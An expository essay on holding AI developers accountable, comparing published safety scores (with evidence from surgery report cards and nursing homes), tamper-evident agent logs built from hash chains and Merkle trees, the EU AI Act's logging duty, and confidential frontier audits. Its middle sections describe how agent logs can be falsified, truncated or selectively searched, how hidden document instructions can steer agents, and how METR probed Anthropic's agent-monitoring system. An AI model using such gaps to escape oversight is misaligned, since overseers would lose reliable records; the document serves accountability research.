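u = b/(1 + k) − kw/(1 − k²)

A larger reward therefore raises m, and u falls by k units for every unit that m rises. The table uses b = 1 and k = 0.5. Its last three columns show the work's total value to the public, counting a unit of measured effort as 1 and a unit of unmeasured effort as 1, 2 or 3.

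| Reward w | Measured effort m | Unmeasured effort u | Value if u counts 1 | Value if u counts 2 | Value if u counts 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If a unit of unmeasured effort is worth v times as much as a unit of measured effort, each extra unit of m changes the total value by 1 − kv. The score does net harm when v is greater than 1/k, which is 2 here, and net good when v is smaller. Total effort, m plus u, rises in every row, so a developer could truthfully say it was working harder on safety than ever even if the public was getting less from the work.

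Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the best reward depends on the same comparison. When the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the best reward is negative, so the employer would do better to discourage the measured task. Random error in the measure moves the best reward closer to zero but never changes its sign. A rater who makes a test more precise without changing what it tests has therefore not answered the critics' objection.

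The table stops at w = 1 because the developer then has no unmeasured work left to give up. A still larger reward would start to do good again, but only because, in the table, measured work can make up for a complete lack of unmeasured work. That is not always possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care, and a job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner. The builder will work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and does not mind how to divide them, so k = 1. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes the builder concentrate entirely on speed, so the best contract has no bonus.

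### Heart-surgery report cards

In December 1990 New York's health department began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and in November that year Pennsylvania began publishing rates for both hospitals and surgeons. The two states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking hard cases.

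No adjustment of this kind is complete. A database may record that a patient has diabetes without recording how severe it is, and the surgeon usually knows. A surgeon can therefore lower her published death rate by operating better or by turning away patients who are sicker than they look on paper. Even a fair adjustment may not reassure her, because a few unlucky deaths could put her at the bottom of a public list. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said severely ill patients had become harder to place.

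Dranove and his co-authors looked for the same pattern in the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in the other states. They also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, about 1.77 million patients, as well as everyone who had a bypass. Surgeons choose most of their bypass patients, but a heart attack is an emergency, and hospitals have little say in who arrives with one. As a sign of how ill people already were, the researchers used their hospital costs in the year before admission:

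| Average hospital costs in the year before | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients as a group changed in much the same way everywhere. Bypass patients became a healthier group in the two states with report cards, but their health hardly changed elsewhere.

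In those states, a heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose from an average of 13.1% by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on when the researchers assumed that New York's report cards took effect. All of the extra operations were on people who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery from inside, and waited longer for treatment.

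The healthier patients gained little from the additional surgery. Among the sicker ones, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, a large increase given the average of 9.4% for all heart attack patients. Repeat heart attacks rose by nearly half a point. Deaths among sicker patients rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but showed no clear increase in the other. Dranove and colleagues conclude that, at least in the short run, the report cards left patients worse off.

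Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion. New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Eric Peterson and colleagues compared older New Yorkers with the rest of the country and found that deaths after bypass had fallen by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*. They also found that the share of New Yorkers who had the operation out of state had fallen from 12.5% to 11.3%, which was evidence against a suspicion that New York's surgeons were sending their worst cases elsewhere.

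Dranove and his co-authors also found the optimistic result in their own data when they looked only at people who had had a bypass. Among these patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point in the states with report cards, even though the same records show worse results among heart attack patients. The researchers' explanation is that surgeons were operating on healthier people. Peterson's figure on travel does not rule this out, because most of the patients whom surgeons declined may have stayed in New York and gone without the operation.

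Some of the improvement may still have been real. Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* found lower adjusted death rates among Medicare patients from 1994 to 1999 in regions that published results or ran formal improvement programmes. New Jersey, the only region to start its programme during those years, was also the only one where the adjusted rate fell significantly. The timing suggests the programme may have helped, but the study again covers only people who had the operation, and it groups publication with improvement programmes that may have worked without publication.

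The 2003 study covers only two states and at most four years of report cards, and long-run gains could outweigh the early harm if weak surgeons give up bypass surgery and others improve. The researchers checked for a regional trend that began before the policy, the fault that undid the hospital evidence on restaurant grades. The shift in surgery and the rise in heart failure remained when they allowed New York and Pennsylvania a trend of their own. They also found that severely ill heart attack patients increasingly ended up in teaching hospitals, a benefit that supporters of report cards had predicted. They say their results do not show that report cards are harmful in general, and they blame much of the trouble on a design that graded surgeons only on the people they chose to operate on.

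### Nursing homes, factories and law schools

The multitask model predicts that people will neglect unmeasured work, which is slightly different from what the surgeons did when they changed which patients they took. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, tested that prediction on American nursing homes. In 2002 the government began publishing the homes' results on a set of quality measures, while inspectors continued to record other aspects of care that the new policy left out. Lu found that the published measures improved and the unpublished ones deteriorated, as the model predicts. She found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so the most likely explanation is that staff had shifted their attention. Whether residents were worse off overall also depends on how much the neglected aspects of care mattered to them.

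A field experiment gives firmer evidence of causation. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues introduced a bonus for quantity in Chinese factories and collected more than 2,200 observations on 126 workers. The workers produced more, but the quality of their work, which earned no bonus, got worse. A pay bonus is a more direct reward than a good grade in an index, though, so companies may respond less to the grade.

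Nursing homes have also found ways to look better to inspectors. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender found that American homes responded to a central quality inspection by bringing in more and better staff, admitting fewer people and temporarily discharging more residents. Residents probably gain from the extra staff, at least while those staff stay, but they gain nothing from the lower admissions and temporary discharges.

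Where raters rely on what organisations report about themselves, organisations may find it easier to report falsely than to improve. *Under pressure* (2019) examined why ratings had not brought the expected improvement in nursing homes. It found little evidence that the homes had hired too few people or hired badly, and concluded that false reporting was a strong possibility, although it had no direct proof. The AI Safety Index also has to rely on companies' official reports without verifying them.

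The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has long ranked American law schools, partly on their students' entrance-test scores and grades. For a widely cited 2007 paper, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed people who worked at the schools and found that a ranking can partly create the differences it is meant to measure. When a school drops a few places, good applicants avoid it, its students' test scores fall, and the lower scores then support a lower place in the next ranking.

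Their later work describes how staff at nearly all the schools broke the ranking into its components and worked out which ones they could most easily control. Some set targets for test scores and grades, and devised an admissions formula to meet them. Such a formula lowers the chances of an applicant with an unusual history and a mediocre test score, however good a lawyer she might have become.

Espeland and Sauder's *Rating the Rankings* (Contexts, 2009) says much of this distortion arises because one school can rise only if another falls. A school that ignores its ranking will fall as its rivals work to improve theirs, so each spends heavily on its numbers, whether or not students benefit. The AI Safety Index's grades are less prone to this problem, since every company could in principle get a B, but its overall scores still let journalists rank the companies.

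The interviews are good evidence of what schools do and why, but weaker evidence of harm, because almost every American law school was in the ranking, which left no obvious comparison group, and nobody in the study measured whether graduates became worse lawyers. The case for net damage is stronger in heart surgery, where researchers could count readmissions.

### When an imperfect score is better than none

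Defenders of scores can accept nearly everything above and still reply that a flawed grade is better than the vendors' own publicity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* one, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are rare enough, a top score still tends to come from a good system, but if they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from systems that the test gets badly wrong, and selecting for those scores can be counterproductive. This distinction helps defenders because critics who want scores abolished need to show that the strong version applies. A race for points that is merely useless wastes money but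 doesn't make anyone less safe.

The multitask model suggests that the reply holds if the scorecard covers most of what matters, so that v stays below 1/k, and if measured and unmeasured work do not compete much. With k at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the score would do harm only if unmeasured work were worth more than four times as much as measured work. A company can lower k to some extent by giving the two kinds of work to different people, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that employers should group tasks in this way.

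The two kinds of work may help each other, in which case k is negative. Engineers who build a good incident-tracking system to meet an index's criteria may also use it to find faults that no index covers. With k at −0.5 and b still 1, raising w from 0 to 0.5 increases measured effort from 2 to 2.67 and unmeasured effort from 2 to 2.33, so the critics' objection does not apply in this case.

The effect of a score also depends on the developer's existing motive. A company with b = 0 does no unmeasured safety work, so a score can only add to what it does. Conscientious companies already do useful work that nobody counts, and a score can reduce that work. A scorecard might therefore improve the worst developers while making the best ones worse, and a rise in the average score would hide the decline.

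In the small model, publishing a score also leaves b unchanged, but evidence from surgery suggests otherwise. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, used the Pennsylvania report cards to separate surgeons' response to profit from their response to learning something new about their own performance, and found the second four times as large. If a score had a similar effect on a developer's staff and raised b from 1 to 1.5, unmeasured effort in the example would return to 0.67, its level before there was any score. This result is hopeful, but it comes from the same report cards that Dranove and his co-authors found harmful, and a surgeon who wants to do well may still judge herself by the published number. Engineers may take a poor score as personally as surgeons do, but they don't always decide when a product is ready for release.

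Kolstad doubts that consumers are the right audience for quality reports, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. If he is right, raters could get much of the benefit by showing surgeons or developers their results in private, where there is less to gain from gaming them. Lu (2023) disagrees about consumers, and told a US Senate committee that there is compelling evidence that disclosure influences demand and so motivates nursing homes to improve. But Lu also said that report cards lead to cherry-picking of patients and teaching to the test.

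The evidence needed to tell whether published scores distort AI companies' behaviour is hard to get. An index can show that a company publishes more test results than it did last year, but finding out what its engineers stopped doing to produce them would require records of work the index does not count.

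## The case for verifiable logs instead of scores

Advocates of verifiable logs want to give outsiders the records instead of a rater's summary. A developer or deployer would record what its AI system did, and what its staff decided about the system, in a form that nobody can later alter without detection. It would publish or at least preserve the records, and courts, regulators and researchers would use them to judge its conduct.

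A rater decides in advance what a score measures, but readers of a log can investigate their own questions. A court could use the entries to work out whether the benefits office broke the law on a particular afternoon, and a researcher could use the same entries to check whether part-time workers get worse advice than everyone else. Logs also cover what happened to real claimants, while most scores come from tests. Advocates can also argue that logs are harder to game, since a vendor can train a chatbot on 200 test questions but not on next month's conversations. That advantage shrinks if someone publishes a count of a certain kind of entry, because vendors can then target that count as they would any other score.

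AI agents have made the argument more pressing. An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. It acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software, such as to search a database or send an email. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) argue in *Agent Flight Recorder* that long-running agents fail mostly through a wrong sequence of actions, and that an average score doesn't help anyone find the step that went wrong. Zhang (2026) goes further in *Right to History*, arguing that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an agent does on their own hardware, much as they are entitled to see the data that organisations hold about them.

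### What an AI audit log should hold

Suppose that in September the benefits office replaces its chatbot with an agent that can open claims, ask for documents and, with a caseworker's approval, close claims. On 9 September the agent closes the claim of a man who says he had asked for more time to send his payslips. The office replies that a caseworker approved the closure. An investigator would need roughly the records below. The last column shows one way to divide access to them.

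| Part of the log | Sample content | Who might read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of the model and of the policy it must follow | benefits-agent-2, policy 7 | Everyone |
| Changes of configuration | A manager allows the agent to close claims; her name and reason | Regulator and auditor; everyone else sees a summary |
| Input | The man asks for more time | The man, his lawyer, the regulator |
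| Tool calls and their results | The agent looks up the claim and later closes it | The man, his lawyer, the regulator |
| Output | The letter telling him the claim is closed | The man, his lawyer, the regulator |
| Human approval | Caseworker 31 approves the closure at 15:12 | The man sees the time; the regulator also sees the name |
| Hashes and signatures | Strings that let readers check the other rows | Everyone |

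Bindschaedler and colleagues would record separately what the model proposed, what command ran and what changed as a result, because a fault can occur at any of these points. They would also record which documents the agent had read, since a malicious instruction hidden in a document can affect what the agent does several steps later. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) calls for a log entry even when the system refuses or postpones an action, including the rule that applied and the reason.

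Ojewale and colleagues want the record to start much earlier, with the training data, the training runs, the tests and the decision to release the model. Without those entries, an investigator could find out which model closed the man's claim, but not who had judged it ready for the job or what tests that person had seen.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the log. They argue that the reasoning varies between models and versions, that logging it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. An investigator would therefore see that the agent proposed closing the claim but would have to guess why.

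### From a hash to a signed root

Suppose the log for 9 September has eight entries:

1. The office switches to a new version of the model.
2. A manager allows the agent to close claims.
3. The man asks for more time.
4. The agent looks up his claim.
5. The agent asks to close it.
6. A caseworker approves.
7. The agent closes the claim.
8. The agent sends him a letter.

The office could protect these entries with a hash chain like the one in the chatbot's log. With the widely used SHA-256 function, every hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same one. As a formula, the chain is:

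cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If an ombudsman wrote down c₈ that evening and someone later rewrites entry 3, she can recalculate the chain and see that it no longer ends in c₈.

Checking a long chain is slow, because the ombudsman needs everything between the disputed entry and the hash she wrote down. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one randomly chosen event was in a chain of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. Their own design needed 3 KB. It uses a Merkle tree, in which the program hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and carries on until one hash is left:

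| Level | Hashes | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom | h₁, h₂, … h₈ | One hash for each entry |
| Second | h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆, h₇₈ | For example, h₅₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆) |
| Third | h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈ | For example, h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈) |
| Root | R | R = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈) |

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the man's lawyer has a copy of entry 6, the approval, and the root R. The office sends her three more hashes: h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. She then:

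1. hashes entry 6 to get h₆;
2. combines it with h₅ to get h₅₆;
3. combines that with h₇₈ to get h₅₆₇₈;
4. combines that with h₁₂₃₄ and compares the result with R.

If they match, entry 6 was in the log in exactly those words, and the lawyer knows this without reading the other seven entries. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so a log with a billion entries needs proofs of about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. For a log of 10,000 entries, Zhang's system produces proofs of 448 bytes, which is exactly 14 hashes. The 3 KB proof from Crosby and Wallach's prototype was larger than its 27 hashes alone required, but still a tiny fraction of 800 MB.

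A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one. Suppose the ombudsman noted the root R₆ = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆) when the log had six entries, and the root R when it had eight. The office sends her h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. She recalculates R₆ from the first two and R from all three. If both match her notes, the office has added entries without changing the first six.

The office also signs each root with its private key. Anyone can check the signature, so the office can't later deny having issued that root. But it could still keep two logs, each with valid signatures and proofs. It could show the regulator one in which a caseworker approved the closure and show the ombudsman another in which nobody did. To catch this, the regulator and the ombudsman only have to compare their 32-byte roots for the same number of entries. If the roots differ, the two signatures are evidence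 that the office kept two logs.

Outside witnesses can make this comparison routine. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever adds an entry immediately passes the signed root to auditors, who exchange the roots they have seen. The design assumes that at least one auditor is honest. It also assumes that somebody checks the entries, because an operator who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

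### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

The web has relied on logs of this kind for years. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to that web address. A careless or hacked authority could issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal, and the bank might never find out. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, certificates go into public logs built as Merkle trees, where the bank can watch for certificates it never requested. According to Zhang, the system now protects billions of certificates.

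A log first returns a signed promise to add a certificate within a fixed maximum delay. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) explains that auditors find out afterwards if the log missed that deadline. Browser makers can stop trusting an authority that issues bad certificates, which would ruin its business. This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because somebody reads the record, can demand an explanation and can impose a serious penalty.

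AI logs lack several of the conditions that helped certificate logs work. Certificates are already public, but benefits claims are private. A certificate's owner has a reason to look for forgeries, while a claimant may not know that an agent handled the case. Chrome and Safari also reject public certificates that come without signed promises to log them, so a certificate kept out of the logs is nearly useless. An agent can close a claim without a record unless its designers make the action depend on one.

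### What a valid proof leaves open

The lawyer's proof shows that entry 6 was in the log, but not that a caseworker approved anything, because a false entry can be hashed in the same way as a true one.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hash chain on a harness, the software that runs an agent and usually also writes its log. The researchers made the harness falsify its record while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

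Records can also be wrong by accident. The same researchers ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. But Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

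A log can also be incomplete. A hash chain that loses its newest entries still verifies. Shaw produced this failure by setting a database to confirm each entry before the entry was safely on disk, and then crashing the database. Over five runs, it lost seven decisions that it had confirmed and clients had received, yet every chain passed its checks. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who recalculates a chain can confirm that nobody has cut it short. For the newest entries, this is true only if someone outside holds a later hash. Even an outside hash can't show that the office failed to write an entry in the first place.

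Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this into a short proof. Adapted to the benefits office, the claim to check is "a caseworker approved every closure", and the proof compares two possible histories:

- In the first, the agent closes two claims, both with approval.
- In the second, it also closes a third without approval, and the office leaves that closure out of the log.

The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log can't declare the claim true, because the same verdict would be wrong in the second history. Signatures and hashes don't help, since they cover the same two entries either way. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one closure that certainly happened and a complete register of approvals that doesn't include it. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs a record of every closure from a source other than the office.

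Even when a log is complete, its operator can leave records out of search results. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes an operator who returns ten records when twenty match the request, and each of the ten passes every check. The paper suggests sending records to several independent logs and searching all of them, so that one dishonest operator can't hide a record alone. Another partial solution, from Crosby and Wallach, is to label the entries in the tree with searchable attributes, such as a claim number, so that the operator can prove a search left nothing out. This works only for attributes that somebody thought to label.

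Even a true and complete log doesn't establish whether the agent should have closed the claim. Zhao distinguishes a click in the agent's own interface from a permission that a separate server issued for that exact action, and treats only the second as good evidence of approval. Neither shows what the caseworker understood when she approved. Benefits law determines whether it was lawful to refuse the man more time. Log advocates accept this limit and intend to leave such questions to courts and regulators.

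But their plan assumes that outsiders can read a record well enough to judge from it, and Dai and colleagues found that people are bad at noticing false records. They made one careful change to each of 115 records, then showed the altered copies and the originals to different people, with three reading each copy. By majority vote, people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The AI reader that best distinguished the two flagged 49% and 5%. Readers were much better at identifying the fault the agent had been trying to fix, so the records were useful to readers who could already trust them.

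### Partial remedies and their costs

Several proposals from 2026 try to close these gaps. One delays each action until it has been recorded. Shaw studied a service that decides whether an agent's tool call may go ahead. The service writes each decision to disk before returning it, and if it can't write, it returns no decision. Shaw tested it with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, full disks and broken network connections, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision a client received had exactly one record in the log.

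The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived too late, so a recorded "allow" doesn't prove that the action happened. By default, the product lets a call run if the service doesn't respond, and leaves a note that it did so. The rule that nothing runs without a recorded decision applies only if an organisation changes this setting.

Waiting for the disk slows a logging service down. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a service that returns a signed receipt for each decision, stating whether the record would survive a crash. It handled 27,193 requests a second when it didn't wait for the disk and about 242 when it did, and the typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Shaw's service handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for each customer organisation, ranging from 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions. That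 median is about five million decisions a day, more than any city benefits office needs but possibly far too few for a company with a popular consumer product. Shaw and Beshane each tested on a single computer, so the large gap between waiting and not waiting is more informative than the exact speeds.

Another approach is to keep a second record that the harness doesn't control. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of what passed between harness and model and compared it with the harness's record. They treated entries missing from the harness's record as omissions and entries missing from the ledger as fabrications. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copies matched the ledger exactly. The benefits office rents its model, so its vendor may already hold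 a second record of every exchange, although the vendor also has an interest in the outcome.

The second writer can also be whoever receives an agent's request. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an organisation checks each request from another organisation's agent and, if it allows the action, records it in its own signed log. If the benefits agent asked a bank for the man's statements, the bank's log would expose any attempt by the office to hide the request. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. A missing message then leaves a visible gap if another message cited it or somebody kept a receipt for it.

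These schemes can't record what happens outside their channels. Du and Chen accept that an instruction given in a manager's phone call, for example, goes unrecorded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a participant's signature proves only that the participant vouched for the record, not that the act happened. Two writers with the same employer could also agree on a false account. In Zhao's example, the second record comes from an email gateway run by another team in the same firm, which might satisfy an internal auditor but not a court.

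The table compares the designs whose makers discuss cost:

| Design | What it adds to a simple hash chain | Cost | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaw | No answer until the record is on disk | About 45% of the server's time per decision at low load | Whether the permitted action took place |
| Beshane | A signed receipt that states whether the record would survive a crash | About 112 times fewer requests a second if every record must survive | Actions that bypass the service |
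| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event; $2.30 per 100,000 events | Events that never reach the recorder |
| Zhang | A record of every agent action on the user's own computer | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action | An owner with full control of the computer can rebuild the log |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Training, testing, approvals and waivers in the same log | "Modest overhead", with no measurements | Events that staff or software fail to report |

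Adding hashes and signatures slows a system only slightly, while making sure that a record survives a crash slows it far more. The lifecycle trail, the broadest design, is the only one whose overhead has not been measured. Much of that overhead would probably be the time managers and engineers spend writing down their reasons, which a test of software speed would not measure.

### Publishing commitments instead of records

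If the benefits office published its whole log, anyone could read about the man's income. Competitors could copy the vendor's instructions to the model, and attackers could study which requests got past its safeguards. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that detailed logs can be used to monitor staff. Individual decisions can be published where little of their content is private, as in the EU's database of online platforms' moderation decisions, but benefits claims are poorly suited to this.

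The middle course is to publish only *commitments*, which are short strings that tie the organisation to one version of the log without revealing it. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the organisation encrypts each entry's contents and keeps them. For each batch of entries, it publishes a 32-byte commitment called a Merkle root, along with a link to the previous root. Each entry has its own decryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those entries. But if a court forces the organisation to hand over the key for a whole batch, every entry in that batch becomes readable.

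*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* stores the details of tool calls as hashes so that people can check the log without seeing sensitive content. But as Beshane points out, a hash doesn't protect information that is easy to guess. If the office published a plain hash of the man's weekly working hours, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 80 and see which one matched. The usual solution is to combine each item with a long, secret random number before hashing it.

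Commitments also let the office delete old data. If it erases an entry's encrypted contents but keeps the hash, the rest of the tree can still be verified. Crosby and Wallach's design also lets an operator prove that it deleted only what an agreed rule allowed, such as entries more than five years old.

However, the public can't learn anything about the office's conduct from a list of roots, which only stops the office from changing its account later. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a root doesn't oblige anyone to hand over the entries behind it, and that the parties need a separate arrangement for that. If the office loses the man's entries or refuses to release them, the root shows that the office once had a particular log, but the lawyer still can't read it. The proposal therefore depends heavily on who has a legal right to see the entries.

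### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The EU has gone furthest toward making AI logs compulsory. Article 12 of its AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include certain systems for recruitment, education and access to essential services. An agent that assesses people's eligibility for benefits would probably count as high-risk, but a chatbot that only explains the benefit rules may not.

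The logs must cover events that help people notice when a system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and that help its provider and deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 gives a detailed minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

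Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, outside witnesses or a second writer, and it has no provision on public access. Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs if the authority makes a reasoned request. The EU's public database of high-risk systems does not include their logs. Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. A claimant who discovers a mistake a year later may therefore find that the logs have been deleted.

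None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which blames late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and essential services;
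- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Standards could fill in these details, and Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international one on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. From December 2027, a regulator will be able to demand the benefits agent's log if the agent counts as high-risk. Article 12 does not give the same right to the man whose claim the agent closed, though data-protection law may entitle him to the parts of the log that concern him.

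## The case for confidential audits with published findings

A log that only regulators may read is of little use unless they employ people who can interpret it. Advocates of confidential audits think most of what matters about an AI company also takes expertise to interpret, including how it trained a model, what worried its staff before the launch and how well it protects its systems from theft. A company can't safely publish all of this, because thieves and competitors could use it.

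Advocates of confidential audits argue that grades compiled from public documents mainly reward good writing. A company with a thorough safety policy but careless engineers can outscore one whose engineers are careful but whose policy is poor. A survey like the AI Safety Index's adds only what the company chooses to say about itself. Advocates would instead have independent experts read private records, question staff and publish their conclusions.

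METR, an American nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, has done some work of this kind. Its *Updates* page records that in early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI had found more vulnerabilities. A rater could not have found any of these by reading the two companies' safety policies.

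### What auditors would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the main statement of this position. It proposes giving outside experts extensive access to a leading developer's private information, under strict security, so they can check the company's claims about safety and security and whether its conduct meets the relevant standards. Several of its authors work for METR and other groups that already assess AI companies. They know the work well, but their employers would gain from more demand for it.

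An audit of this kind would cover four risks: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by AI systems; theft of models or user data; and wider social effects, such as addiction to AI. It would examine the company as a whole, because a model can pass every test and still be poorly guarded, and a model that never goes on sale can still do harm inside the company. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error".

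The auditors would need to see the model's internal workings, its training process and how the company divides its computing power. They would also read governance records and interview staff. A few of them might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system might summarise whatever the company can't share even on those terms, although the auditors would then have to trust the summary. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

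Outsiders who hold a company's secrets are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

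### Levels of assurance and the answer to Goodhart's law

Since some audits check far more than others, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at the organisation. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at AAL-4. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

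Any audit possible today can therefore miss a determined deception. An auditor who sees only the records a company hands over can't be sure that no others exist, which is similar to Zhao's point about logs.

Goodhart's law threatens audits as well as scores. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own metrics, change an audit's scope as problems emerge, and protect the criteria against gaming. A developer can't train a model on a test it has never seen, and neglecting ungraded work is risky if an auditor might ask about any of it. In the multitask model's terms, the auditor tries to leave as little work unmeasured as possible.

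If audit criteria are hidden, outsiders can't tell whether they are sensible. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but the more an auditor reveals about a procedure, the easier it is for the next company to prepare for it. They acknowledge that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise".

A finding can also go out of date within days. One proposal is to attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when a condition no longer holds. Under that rule, the benefits office would have lost its grade A on the afternoon its engineer replaced the prompt template.

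### METR at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster research produces better AI, which could speed up research further and leave people less time to react.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly six months of one person's time, and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included measurements from training runs, the computing power each kind of training used, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but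 Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

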